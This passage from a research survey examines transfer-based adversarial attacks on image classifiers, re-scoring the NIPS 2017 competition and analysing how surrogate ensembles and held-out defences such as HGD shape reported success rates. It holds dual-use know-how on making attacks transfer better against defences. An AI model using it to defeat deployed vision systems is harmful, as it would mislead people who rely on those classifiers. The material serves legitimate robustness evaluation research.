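TSAIL's defence was HGD, the same denoising network that decides between RAP and VMI-FGSM in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels. It removed much of the noise, but the classifier amplified what remained from layer to layer until the label changed. They then trained the denoiser on the classifier's own activations instead. If $f_l$ is the output of a late layer, $x$ the original picture and $\hat{x}$ the cleaned one, HGD minimises

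$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1 .$$

Liao and colleagues tested an Inception v3 classifier on images they altered by up to 16/255 using Inception v4. Its accuracy was 41.0% without a defence, 55.7% with the pixel denoiser and 72.2% with HGD.

HGD's lead on mean accuracy was secure. HGD kept only 11.8% accuracy against the attack that hurt it most, while Moraes's entry kept at least 53.6%. Even so, the pool would have needed between 14 and 29 extra copies of that attack to put Moraes ahead.

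The mean is a strange measure of security, though, because it is the accuracy to expect if the attacker picks one of the 145 programs at random. About half of the non-targeted attacks ranked below FGSM, and Kurakin and colleagues describe the targeted ones as much weaker than the non-targeted ones. An attacker who used the program that works best on HGD would fool it on 88% of the pictures. Kurakin and colleagues note the low worst-case accuracies but still read the 95% as a sign that real applications may reach a reasonable level of robustness against attackers without access to the model. That conclusion depends on attackers not finding a program that works well against the defence they face.

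### Re-scoring the attack track

TSAIL won the attack track by 2,514 points over Sangxia, about half the points available from a single defence. On the defence where TSAIL did worst, it fooled only 682 of the 5,000 pictures (13.64%). Sangxia's lowest score against any defence was 34.12%, so it fooled at least 1,706 pictures on TSAIL's worst defence, a lead of at least 1,024 points. With three more copies of that defence in the pool, Sangxia would have gained at least 3,072 points on TSAIL and won. Fewer copies could have been enough if Sangxia scored above its minimum there.

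That defence was almost certainly TSAIL's own. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the winning attack's official success rate against HGD as 13.6%, which matches that attack's worst case. Liao and colleagues trained the competition version of HGD on 14 kinds of attack at 16/255, most of them iterative attacks on several models at once. TSAIL's entry in the attack track was of this kind. Huang's tilting and stretching may have produced noise that was less common in HGD's training data, though nobody has tested this.

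The number of copies of HGD can also represent the share of similar defences in the population. By the calculation used for RAP and VMI-FGSM, Sangxia has the higher expected success rate once defences like HGD make up more than about 3.2% of the population. HGD was just under 1% of the pool. A large pool does not establish which of two attacks has the higher expected success rate if their success rates are close on most defences but very different on one kind.

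Someone outside the organising team re-scored the entries with a method modelled on PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and iwiwi came first. The iwiwi team takes this as evidence that its attack is especially effective against strong defences. But its worst-case score was the lowest of the top five, so at least one defence stopped it nearly as well as HGD stopped TSAIL. All three attacks faced the same defences, but TSAIL wins on the mean, Sangxia on the worst case and iwiwi on the PageRank-like score.

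### How unknown the defences were

The attackers could not query the defences, but they had a good idea of what many of them contained. One of the organisers' baselines was the Inception-ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with ensemble adversarial training. It came first among 70 submissions in the first development round with a score of 95.3%, while the runner-up scored 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights in a file with 18 August 2017 in its name, about six weeks before the final deadline. In the final round the same model scored 77.3% and ranked 56th, and one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%.

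Other things had changed besides publication. The attacks improved from round to round, and the final used new images. These changes could explain much of the drop in the mean, but they are unlikely to explain a worst-case error rate of 98.1%. The strongest transferred attack in Tramèr and colleagues' own tests had produced an error rate of 27.0% at 16/255, a larger perturbation limit than the competition's average of about 10/255.

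The TSAIL, iwiwi and Huang attacks all included the published baseline in their surrogate ensembles. TSAIL used four standard models and four adversarially trained ones, including Tramèr and colleagues' Inception-ResNet v2 and two Inception v3 networks that the same group had trained and published. The adversarially trained models together had 45% of the ensemble's weight. Four of iwiwi's eight surrogates and two of Huang's seven were adversarially trained. The iwiwi team also fed the baseline's gradients to their network as an extra input because they considered it the strongest publicly available defence.

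Defenders used the same file. The iyswim team (Cihang Xie and colleagues) randomly resized and padded each picture before passing it to the published Inception-ResNet v2, and averaged the network's predictions over 30 such copies. Moraes randomly perturbed the picture before passing it to the same network. HGD cleaned the pictures given to four classifiers, two of them from Tramèr and colleagues. Fourth-placed erko smoothed the picture with a median filter, which replaces each pixel by the median of a 2 by 2 window, and then averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained models. Tramèr and colleagues write in their main text that a majority of the final submissions built on their model, and in a footnote that a majority of the top ones did. Either way, the only unknown part of many defences was the processing applied before a network that the attackers could inspect.

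Without that processing, Inception-ResNet v2 had a mean accuracy of 77.3% and a worst case of 1.9%. Random resizing and padding raised these to 92.4% and 25.2%, while Moraes's random perturbation gave 87.2% and 53.6%. Much of the bare network's loss of accuracy must therefore have come from noise that the attackers had fitted closely to its exact weights.

Before the deadline, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, the only member of the team erko, ran an experiment that separates the effect of the filter from that of the overlap. He attacked a combination of four adversarially trained models, using a different set of surrogates each time. Judging by the percentages, he probably used only 160 pictures.

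| Surrogates | Error rate without the filter | Error rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Seven standard models | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| The four defending models themselves | 100.0% | 39.4% |
| Five standard and four adversarially trained models | 99.4% | 43.1% |

The filter slightly weakened the defence against an attacker with only standard models, but helped a great deal when the attacker had the defending models. On this evidence, the filter mainly cancels the advantage that the attacker gets from the shared checkpoints. A defence with unpublished weights would not need the filter for that purpose, and its result in a competition like this one would be weak evidence of how it fares elsewhere.

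Results in the targeted track suggest the same overlap. TSAIL found that its targeted images did not transfer between models at all, so it attacked public models it expected to find among the defences. For limits below 8/255 it attacked only two, the standard Inception v3 (weight 1/3) and the published Inception-ResNet v2 (weight 2/3). FatFingers also measured hit rates close to zero between different single models. Yet TSAIL won with a mean hit rate of 40.2% over 105 defences, while every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence. If targeted images rarely work outside the ensemble, the most likely explanation for the 40.2% is that a large share of the defences classified images much as the public checkpoints did.

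Results for the published Inception-ResNet v2 give some idea of how much it helps an attack to include the target model in its ensemble. When Dong and colleagues held this model out and used MI-FGSM to attack the other six in their study, on ImageNet validation images at 16/255, the resulting images fooled it 23.3% of the time. In the competition, where the ensemble included the model, the official success rate was 93.0%, even though the average perturbation limit was lower. The two tests used different images and slightly different ensembles, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 70 points.

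### Huang's hold-out test

Huang also tested his attack on models outside his ensemble. He selected 18,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 labels correctly and altered them by up to 16/255.

| Model | In the ensemble? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Yes | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 92.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Yes | 92.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | Yes | 87.4% |
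| Inception v3, adversarial training | Yes | 83.7% |
| Inception v4 | No | 91.7% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with two outside models | No | 62.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with three outside models | No | 58.1% |

Inception v4 was held out, but its rate is within about a point of those for ResNet-50 and the standard Inception-ResNet v2, which were in the ensemble. Huang reports that transfer to many other public models without defences was also close to or above 90%. Once an ensemble contains several standard models, another standard model adds very little to a hold-out test.

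The rates for the two held-out adversarially trained models are 21 to 29 points below those for the two in the ensemble. Even the held-out models were fairly similar to the Inception-ResNet v2 in Huang's ensemble. The same group had trained them by the same method, using outside models whose architectures were the same as, or close to, ones he used. He might have expected a larger drop against a different kind of defence, and his lowest score in the competition was 34.1%.

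Huang's mean over the whole pool was 77.7%, well above the 58% to 63% he got on held-out defended models, although the competition used smaller limits on average. Part of the difference comes from weak entries, since about half of the defences did worse than the published baseline. The rest probably comes from overlap, because many of the better entries contained a network from his ensemble. The hold-out figures are therefore a better starting point than the competition score for predicting his success against a defence built on unpublished weights.

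### From competition to standard test

The two published accounts of the winning ensemble disagree about one of its eight surrogates. TSAIL's section of the competition report lists ResNet v2-101, while Dong and colleagues list ResNet-152 in their own paper. The other seven surrogates, the weights and the ten steps are the same in both.

Xie and colleagues re-ran the version of the attack with ResNet-152 in 2018 to compare it with two others. These were DI²-FGSM, their own attack based on random resizing and padding, and M-DI²-FGSM, which adds momentum. They lacked the resources to run the whole pool of defences, so they rebuilt the top three and added three of the organisers' baselines. They used 5,000 images and sampled perturbation limits as in the competition.

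| Target | MI-FGSM, official result | MI-FGSM, re-run | M-DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (HGD) | 13.6% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| iyswim | 43.2% | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Anil Thomas | 43.9% | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 94.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 93.0% | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| Inception v3 | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Mean of all six | 64.2% | 66.4% | 73.0% |
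| Mean of the top three defences | 33.6% | 35.7% | 51.4% |
| Mean of the three baselines | 94.9% | 97.1% | 94.5% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the gap between the official result and their re-run to the random limits. This is plausible, since the average of 50 draws from 4, 8, 12 and 16 has a standard deviation of about 0.6. But if the winning entry contained ResNet v2-101, they also re-ran a slightly different attack. The gap of 2.2 points is more than four times TSAIL's winning margin of 0.5. All competitors faced the same draw, but a high draw could still have helped whichever attack did relatively better at large limits.

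M-DI²-FGSM has an average success rate of 73.0%, against 66.4% for the competition winner, MI-FGSM. Half of that average comes from the three baselines, which the attacker could inspect because they were in the surrogate ensemble. M-DI²-FGSM is slightly worse than MI-FGSM on the baselines. On the three submitted defences it is 15.7 points better, but its success rate is only 51.4%. Including the baselines therefore raises its average success rate and reduces its lead over MI-FGSM to 6.6 points.

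The improvement also depends on the defence. It is 24.1 points against iyswim's entry, the random resizing and padding that Xie and his colleagues had submitted themselves. It is 17.8 points against Anil Thomas's mixture of JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, and only 5.1 against HGD. Xie and his colleagues note that HGD and Thomas's defence process images quite differently from their attack, and they expect the advantage to carry over to submissions they did not run. The small gain against HGD is a reason to doubt this. Gains were largest where the defence's processing most resembled the attack's, and by 2018 attack designers could read how each defence worked before designing an attack.

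This re-run combined most of the elements of what became a standard test. The surrogates and held-out models were already in use. Dong and colleagues had studied Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2, ResNet-152 and three networks from ensemble adversarial training. Xie and colleagues used the same seven in their main experiments, where they attacked a single standard network and treated the adversarially trained ones as held-out defences. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, M-DI²-FGSM fooled Inception v4 63.9% of the time and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 7.0% of the time. Both groups published their code and wrote that they hoped others would use their attacks as a benchmark.

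The competition's leading defences were also available, at least in rebuilt form, and the 1,000 development images were public. IEEE DataPort's *NIPS 2017* collection offers the images as a separate dataset called ImageNet-NIPS. Anyone with a new attack could now download the images, surrogates and defences, and compare their results with published numbers.

The test that grew out of the 2017 competition is convenient but lacks the original's main safeguards. In the competition, the test images were secret, attackers had to commit to a program before the final, and defenders were still changing their entries. In the later test, the inventor of an attack has the images and the defences on the same computer and can keep adjusting the attack until its results improve. The pool also shrank from 105 defences to a handful, including HGD.

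## Choosing the surrogate models

An evaluator chooses the public models used to build the adversarial images before testing those images on any held-out defence. Most papers use a single ResNet-50 or average three or four convolutional networks. The number of surrogates mainly affects the success rates, while the kind of surrogate can change which attack performs best.

Four benchmarks differ in how much they vary the surrogate. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) attacks networks of four types. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, which runs most of its attacks from each of ten surrogates in turn. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks that query the target as well as transfer attacks. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues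 has the most attacks but mostly uses one surrogate.

| Benchmark | Surrogates on ImageNet | Targets | Transfer attacks | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 7, one at a time | 18 | 12 | 5,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 10, one at a time | 25 | more than 30 | 5,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 5 | 17 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 by default, four networks for ensembles | 13 | more than 100 | 1,000 |

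Results from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues use a perturbation limit of 8/255, half the limit Yu and Wang use, and they report the target model's accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

A convolutional network passes small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. The older surrogates are all convolutional, and adversarial images made on them fool transformers much less often. The table gives Wang and colleagues' measured success rates for MI-FGSM, first with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and then with four convolutional surrogates attacked together.

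| Target | ResNet-50 alone | Four convolutional surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 100.0% (now a surrogate) |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 99.9% (now a surrogate) |
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | 99.5% (now a surrogate) |
| ViT (transformer) | 14.5% | 32.2% |
| PiT (transformer) | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 28.1% | 65.3% |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 43.4% |
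| HGD (denoising network) | 17.9% | 63.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 31.4% |
| NRP (purification network) | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| DiffPure (diffusion purification) | 13.3% | 20.6% |

With ResNet-50 alone, the mean success rate is 49.6% on the three other convolutional networks and 22.8% on the four transformers. The three extra surrogates raise the transformer mean to 54.4%. They also make three of the thirteen targets models that the attacker can inspect. Success on those three raises the benchmark's overall average but doesn't show how well the attack works on unknown models.

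The gains are much less even across the five defences than across the transformers. The mean for the defences rises from 31.5% to 50.4%, but HGD and NRP account for 85% of that gain. Both clean the picture and pass it to a classifier, so gains this large would be expected if that classifier is, or resembles, one of the added surrogates. The gains against adversarial training and randomised smoothing are only 2.8 and 4.0 points. In this pool, then, four surrogates help a great deal against two defences and hardly at all against two others, which the mean alone doesn't show.

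Using a better attack on one surrogate can raise the success rate more than adding three surrogates. MEF, which searches for flat regions of the loss, fools ViT 68.4% of the time using only ResNet-50. OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the picture, reaches 90.6%. So the lower success rate on transformers is partly due to MI-FGSM. MEF and OPS compute more gradients, and Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report the computation used.

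The drop is steeper in the tests by Yu and colleagues. With MI-FGSM and ResNet-50, they fooled three other convolutional networks 52.2% of the time on average and seven transformers 8.1% of the time. Their Swin model was fooled by only 5.5% of the images, compared with 28.1% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Yu and colleagues found that larger transformers are harder to fool, so a difference in Swin versions could explain some of the gap. They also used only images that all seven surrogates label correctly, which removes borderline cases.

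Attacks transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. With ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled four convolutional networks 24.5% of the time and six other transformers 40.6% of the time. With the best attack for each surrogate, 5.6% of images made on ViT-B/16 fooled all eighteen targets, compared with 1.2% of those made on ResNet-50.

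### The surrogate can reverse the ranking

Changing the surrogate can reverse the order of two attacks on the same target. Yu and colleagues compared PGD, an iterative attack that normally starts from a random point, with TI, which adapts the gradient to shifted copies of the image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TI did better than PGD on six of the seven transformers, but with ViT-B/16, PGD did better on all six other transformers. On the small transformer ViT-S/16, the success rates were 6.3% for TI and 3.8% for PGD with ResNet-50, and 39.8% and 57.6% with ViT-B/16.

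Li and colleagues found a similar reversal between FIA and NAA, two attacks that disrupt features in a middle layer of the surrogate. FIA weights the features by their average gradient over randomly masked copies of the image, while NAA estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. Both ran on top of I-FGSM, and the numbers are the mean accuracy of nine other models under attack.

| Surrogate | FIA | NAA |
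|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| VGG-19 | 71.9% | 78.4% |
| Inception v3 | 83.8% | 76.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B (recent convolutional network) | 80.4% | 63.9% |
| ViT-B | 76.1% | 65.0% |

In the benchmark, FIA is stronger than NAA on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but NAA is stronger on the other eight surrogates. A paper that used only those two, which are the most familiar surrogates, would have reported that FIA is stronger.

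The ranking also depends on the base attack. When Li and colleagues replaced I-FGSM with a combination of added noise, dropped patches, resizing, shifting and momentum, NAA averaged 42.6% over the ten surrogates, almost the same as the combination without it (42.4%). Many published methods look good partly because papers test them on a weak base attack.

Li and colleagues conclude that transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks, but their evidence is mixed. With plain I-FGSM, ResNet-50 was the strongest of the ten surrogates, reducing the other models' accuracy to 87.8%. With the combined attack, it came fourth (35.7%), behind ViT-B (32.7%), ConvNeXt-B and BEiT-B but ahead of the transformer Swin-B (45.2%).

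Part of ViT-B's advantage comes from how Li and colleagues calculate the mean. They leave out the surrogate itself, so ResNet-50's mean includes the difficult target ViT-B, while ViT-B's mean includes the easier target ResNet-50. The next table uses only the eight targets common to both surrogates. The attack is the combined attack plus SGM, which sends more of the gradient through a network's skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer).

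| Target | Accuracy left, ResNet-50 as surrogate | Accuracy left, ViT-B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| Inception v3 | 7.9% | 36.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.4% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.5% | 33.7% |
| DeiT-B | 47.6% | 28.8% |
| BEiT-B | 36.8% | 15.6% |
| Swin-B | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.7% | 25.9% |
| Mean of the eight | 29.9% | 28.6% |

The published means for ResNet-50 and ViT-B differ by 3.2 points, but the gap is 1.3 points on the eight targets they share. ResNet-50 does better on all four convolutional networks, and ViT-B does better on the three transformers and on MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. ResNet-50 would have had the better mean if the pool had included one more convolutional network like VGG-19. ViT-B has the better worst case, since no target keeps more than 37.2% accuracy against its attacks, while one of these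 eight keeps 47.7% against ResNet-50's.

### The same name can mean different weights

Identifying a surrogate requires its training recipe as well as its architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture but were trained differently. Li and colleagues attacked each with SE, which reads a prediction from every transformer block and attacks all the predictions together. With SE added to the combined attack, the other models kept 35.9% accuracy when the surrogate was ViT-B, 24.7% when it was BEiT-B and 18.6% when it was DeiT-B, a difference of up to 17 points from training alone.

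The name "ResNet-50" can also refer to different weights. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision has updated its ResNet weights and that the new ones, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust. They recommend the new weights, which a user gets by asking for the default. A success rate reported in an older paper with ResNet-50 as the surrogate may therefore come from the old weights.

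Fine-tuning a surrogate before the attack can matter more than adding other surrogates. DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each category more closely. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a momentum attack using one ResNet-50 with its original weights scored 14.5% on ViT, 40.6% on the adversarially trained model and 13.3% on DiffPure. After DRA retrained the ResNet-50, the same attack scored 75.3%, 70.8% and 75.3%.

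The gain may not survive a stronger attack, though, because a fine-tuned surrogate that helps one attack can hinder another. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning with DRA lowered the other models' accuracy from 87.8% to 48.6% under I-FGSM but raised it from 35.7% to 51.1% under the combined attack. These targets were standard models at a smaller limit, so the two benchmarks do not contradict each other.

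### What more surrogates buy

Attackers can download dozens of ImageNet models for free, but papers usually use only four because the attack must compute a gradient for each surrogate at every step, so computing time and memory grow in proportion to the number of surrogates. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this increase with a selective ensemble attack, which draws a new random set of four models from a collection of twenty at each step. An ordinary ensemble keeps the same four throughout.

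Drawing four surrogates at random at each step works because MI-FGSM's momentum term adds up gradients across steps. At the last of ten steps, the update direction is a sum of 40 gradients. With four fixed surrogates, those gradients come from only four models. If each step draws its four independently from a collection of 20, the expected number of distinct models is $20\,(1 - 0.8^{10})$, or about 18. The attacker gets something close to the average over the whole collection while computing only four gradients per step.

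Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The targets were two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defences (HGD, randomised smoothing and two models trained with ensemble adversarial training).

| Surrogates at each step | Gradients per picture | ViT-B | Randomised smoothing | Mean of all eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 40 | 54.7% | 59.6% | 72.6% |
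| 4 redrawn from 20 | 40 | 77.3% | 76.4% | 88.4% |
| All 20 | 200 | 85.5% | 82.9% | 93.2% |

Redrawing the surrogates at each step gives about three quarters of the gain from using all twenty, with a fifth of the computation. A smaller experiment separates the effect of the number of models used at each step from that of the number used over the whole run. Three fixed surrogates gave a mean success rate of 30.8% on the four defences. Drawing three at each step from a set of four gave 35.1%, and using all four at each step gave 35.2%, so the fourth model provided almost all its benefit without being used at every step.

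Four published methods that adjust the weighting of four fixed surrogates, or smooth the differences between them, achieved much less than this, at 73.2% to 80.4%. One of them took 93 minutes for the 1,000 pictures, compared with 5.9 minutes for redrawing. Yang and colleagues cite a concurrent study of scaling laws for transfer attacks, by Chuan Liu and others, as further evidence that a few well-combined surrogates do much worse than many.

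Elaborate ensemble methods may also be less reliable on unfamiliar targets. *TransferBench* (2025), a benchmark with 17 settings, found that existing ensemble attacks do not generalise to harder pairings of surrogates and targets. In Wang and colleagues' results, CWA, which looks for images near a peak that all the surrogates share, fools three of its four surrogates at least 99.9% of the time. On the transformer ViT, however, it scores 23.9%, compared with 32.2% for equal weighting, and it also does worse on the other three transformers.

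### Where the gains stop

Yang and colleagues enlarged their collection from 4 models to 40, still using 4 at each step. The attack's success rate rose quickly up to about 20 models and slowly after that, partly because an attack that already succeeds 88% of the time can gain at most 12 percentage points, and partly because public models resemble one another.

A small calculation shows the effect of resemblance. Suppose that each surrogate's gradient misses the direction that would work on an unknown target by some random error of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two surrogates have correlation $\rho$. The error of an average over $K$ surrogates then has variance

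$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If $\rho = 0.3$, a value chosen only for illustration, four surrogates reduce the variance to 0.475 of its original value, twenty to 0.335 and forty to 0.318. No number of surrogates reduces it below 0.3. The attacker can lower this limit only by adding models that make different mistakes, as the dependence term in the bound by Yao and colleagues also implies.

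Results from Yang and colleagues quantify this. They built ensembles of four networks from a single family, and one ensemble with a network from each of four families. Their published means include VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 as targets, although these are also surrogates in the VGG and DenseNet ensembles. The means over the other six targets are as follows.

| Four fixed surrogates | Mean of two transformers and four defences |
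|---|---|
| VGG family | 55.2% |
| ResNet family | 65.6% |
| DPN family | 67.4% |
| DenseNet family | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 71.9% |

The mixed ensemble beats the average single family by 7.4 points, but it beats four DenseNets by only 2. All twenty surrogates reach 91.2% on the same six targets, so going from four surrogates to twenty gained more than mixing families did, at least among convolutional networks. However, the twenty were also more varied than the four.

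The choice of surrogates can substantially change the measured success rate. In a small experiment by Yang and colleagues, MI-FGSM attacks on four surrogates together had a mean success rate of 35.2% against four defences. In their main experiment, MI-FGSM with four fixed surrogates reached 73.4% against the same defences. The small experiment probably used Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152, which the paper uses for four-model ensembles elsewhere. Two of the defences were trained on adversarial images made with networks of that generation, so they may be especially resistant to attacks made with these surrogates. If so, testing with the surrogates that most papers inherited from the 2017 competition underestimates how well an attacker with newer public models could do against the same defences.

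Yang and colleagues explain their results by the diversity of the surrogates' gradients, which they measure by cosine similarity. This explanation is less well supported than the success rates. The similarity between models at a single step was 0.0062 with three surrogates and 0.0055 with four, and the similarity between successive steps was 0.0023 and 0.0022 respectively. The gradients are almost at right angles in every case, and such small differences cannot establish that diversity, measured this way, caused the gain. The similarity between steps is also calculated from gradients at two slightly different images, so it reflects the change of image as well as the change of models.

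Adding surrogates also helps less when the attack is already good. With MI-FGSM, going from four fixed surrogates to all twenty raised the mean from 72.6% to 93.2%. With PGN, which steers towards flat regions of the loss, the same change in surrogates raised the mean from 92.9% to 97.6%.

Surrogates can also be varied without training separate models. MBA fine-tunes its surrogates once and then samples many variants of their weights. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it raised the mean success on the four transformers from 54.4% to 71.0%. Zheng and colleagues found a limit to this approach when they combined attacks in pairs. SIA, which cuts the picture into blocks and transforms each one differently, did best of all (78.5%) with an ensemble of separately trained models, but less well with methods that sample variants of a single model. Zheng and colleagues suspect that SIA transforms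 the pictures too heavily for the variants to handle. Another possible explanation is that variants of one model share too many of its errors.

### How many kinds of public model there are

If public models fall into a few groups whose members behave alike, an evaluator needs only one or two surrogates from each. Transfer success is an unreliable measure of this similarity because it also depends on how fragile the target is. Yu and colleagues attacked spiking networks, whose units fire discrete pulses, that they had converted from trained convolutional networks. MI-FGSM fooled these networks 70.3% of the time from ResNet-50, more often than it fooled ordinary convolutional networks, and 69.6% of the time from ViT-B/16. Because the surrogate made almost no difference, the high rate reflects fragile targets and is little evidence of resemblance.

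The useful comparison is how much a target's result changes when the surrogate changes. By that test convolutional networks and transformers are clearly separate groups. There are also divisions inside each:

- ResNet-50 transfers well to DenseNet-121 (67.1% with MI-FGSM) and VGG-16 (62.0%) but poorly to Inception v3 (27.6%).
- In the results of Li and colleagues, the newer convolutional networks ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 keep about 29% accuracy against images from ResNet-50, while VGG-19 keeps less than 3%.
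- ViT-B/16 transfers to other ViT and DeiT models 36% to 63% of the time but to Swin, which computes attention within small windows, only 18.7% of the time.

On these figures, the architectures in common use fall into perhaps five or six groups: older convolutional networks, the Inception line, newer convolutional networks, plain transformers, Swin and MLP-Mixer. The groups are not sharply separated, and they don't account for differences in training recipe, as the three ViT-B models show. Zheng and colleagues also report that adversarial images transfer better between models with the same training strategy.

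All twenty surrogates in Yang and colleagues' collection are convolutional, and twelve come from the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families. Attacks built on them still fooled ViT-B 85.5% of the time, so a large number of surrogates can partly make up for a lack of variety, though it does not guarantee variety. Yang and colleagues also tested ensembles that mix convolutional networks with transformers, and the two kinds did not interfere with each other, so there is little reason to leave transformers out.

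### Choosing and reporting surrogates

There is a good case for using a small, fixed set of surrogates. Yang and colleagues needed 5.9 minutes to attack 1,000 images with four surrogates at each step. Several of the stronger attacks average gradients over 20 copies of each image, which at the same rate would take about two hours, or ten hours with all twenty surrogates at each step. Thirty such attacks would take twelve days on one graphics card instead of two and a half. A shared surrogate also lets a new attack be compared with published results for more than a hundred others, which Wang and colleagues report for ResNet-50.

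A small set also separates attacks better. Yang and colleagues ran eight attacks with four fixed surrogates and with all twenty. Mean success rates ranged from 72.6% to 92.9% with four surrogates but only from 92.7% to 97.7% with twenty, and differences that small are hard to tell from noise. The order hardly changed, as the same five attacks came first in both cases and only the top two swapped places, by a tenth of a point. Four surrogates seem to be enough to rank attacks, as long as all of them are convolutional.

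They are not enough to estimate how dangerous an attack is, because a real attacker can download twenty models as easily as four. They are also not enough to show that a ranking holds in general, since FIA and NAA, or TI and PGD, change places when the surrogate changes kind. These points suggest the following practice:

- **To rank attacks,** run each one from at least two surrogates of different kinds, such as ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and publish both sets of results. If the order differs, the paper can claim only that one attack is better from a given surrogate. This doubles the computation, which is still only about half that of a standard four-model ensemble.
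- **To estimate the threat,** use a large collection that includes transformers and newer convolutional networks, redraw the surrogates at each step, and leave every surrogate out of the targets. Four surrogates give a figure that is too low for an attacker who downloads more.
- **In either case,** fix the surrogates before looking at any held-out score. Name the library and the exact weights, and give the number of gradient computations per picture, so that an attack with 200 gradients does not compete unannounced with one that uses 10.

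None of this requires new models or much new code. For an existing paper that used only ResNet-50 as its surrogate, the useful check that takes the least work is to repeat its two or three closest comparisons with a transformer surrogate.

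## Choosing the held-out defences

Most papers that report results "against defences" still use some version of the set from the 2017 competition: Inception networks with ensemble adversarial training, HGD, and random resizing and padding. Current attacks beat most of these defences using only standard surrogates but do far worse against multi-step adversarial training, so whether an attack looks strong depends largely on which defences are held out.

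Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested both kinds of defence together. In one experiment, they generated adversarial images from the competition's 1,000 development images, using four standard ResNets as surrogates and a perturbation limit of 16/255. They reported success rates for FGSM, MI-FGSM and SSA, a 2022 attack that randomly alters the image's frequency content before each gradient computation.

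| Defence | FGSM | MI-FGSM | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 69.7% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HGD | 37.8% | 75.4% | 94.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 35.6% | 38.6% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50, multi-step adversarial training | 35.9% | 34.1% | 43.7% |
| XCiT-M12 (transformer), multi-step adversarial training | 21.7% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| XCiT-L12 (larger transformer), multi-step adversarial training | 18.7% | 16.3% | 26.0% |

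Eight years of attack design, from FGSM to SSA, raised success rates by 57 points against HGD and 39 against the ensemble-trained network, but by 8 against the robust ResNet-50 and 7 against XCiT-L12. Each success rate for the robust models probably includes some images that they mislabel without any attack, which the next section discusses, but this does not affect the differences between attacks.

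The inherited defences also rank attacks differently. FGSM is the weakest of the fourteen attacks on HGD, 35 points behind the next weakest, but on XCiT-L12 it beats eight of the others, including MI-FGSM. Random resizing barely separates the attacks, because all except FGSM succeed at least 94% of the time.

One reason for the weakness is that HGD and random resizing leave a standard classifier in place, so attack success depends heavily on how closely the surrogates match that classifier. When Chen and colleagues put a ResNet-50 behind random resizing, MI-FGSM fooled it 96.8% of the time with the four ResNets as surrogates, but 80.6% of the time with three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152. The same change of surrogates moved MI-FGSM's success rate on XCiT-L12, which had multi-step adversarial training, only from 16.3% to 18.0%, and SSA's from 26.0% to 26.3%. The choice of standard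 surrogates seems to matter little against such a model.

### From a standard ResNet-50 to a robust one

Djilani and colleagues measured this drop at the stricter limit of 4/255. They ran 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images against two ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one with multi-step adversarial training, so that architecture could not explain any difference. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction.

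Nine of the 13 are transfer attacks, all with a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the only surrogate. They include MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, random resizing (DI-FGSM) and shifting (TI-FGSM). The other five work as follows:

- VNI-FGSM is VMI-FGSM with the gradient computed at a point slightly ahead.
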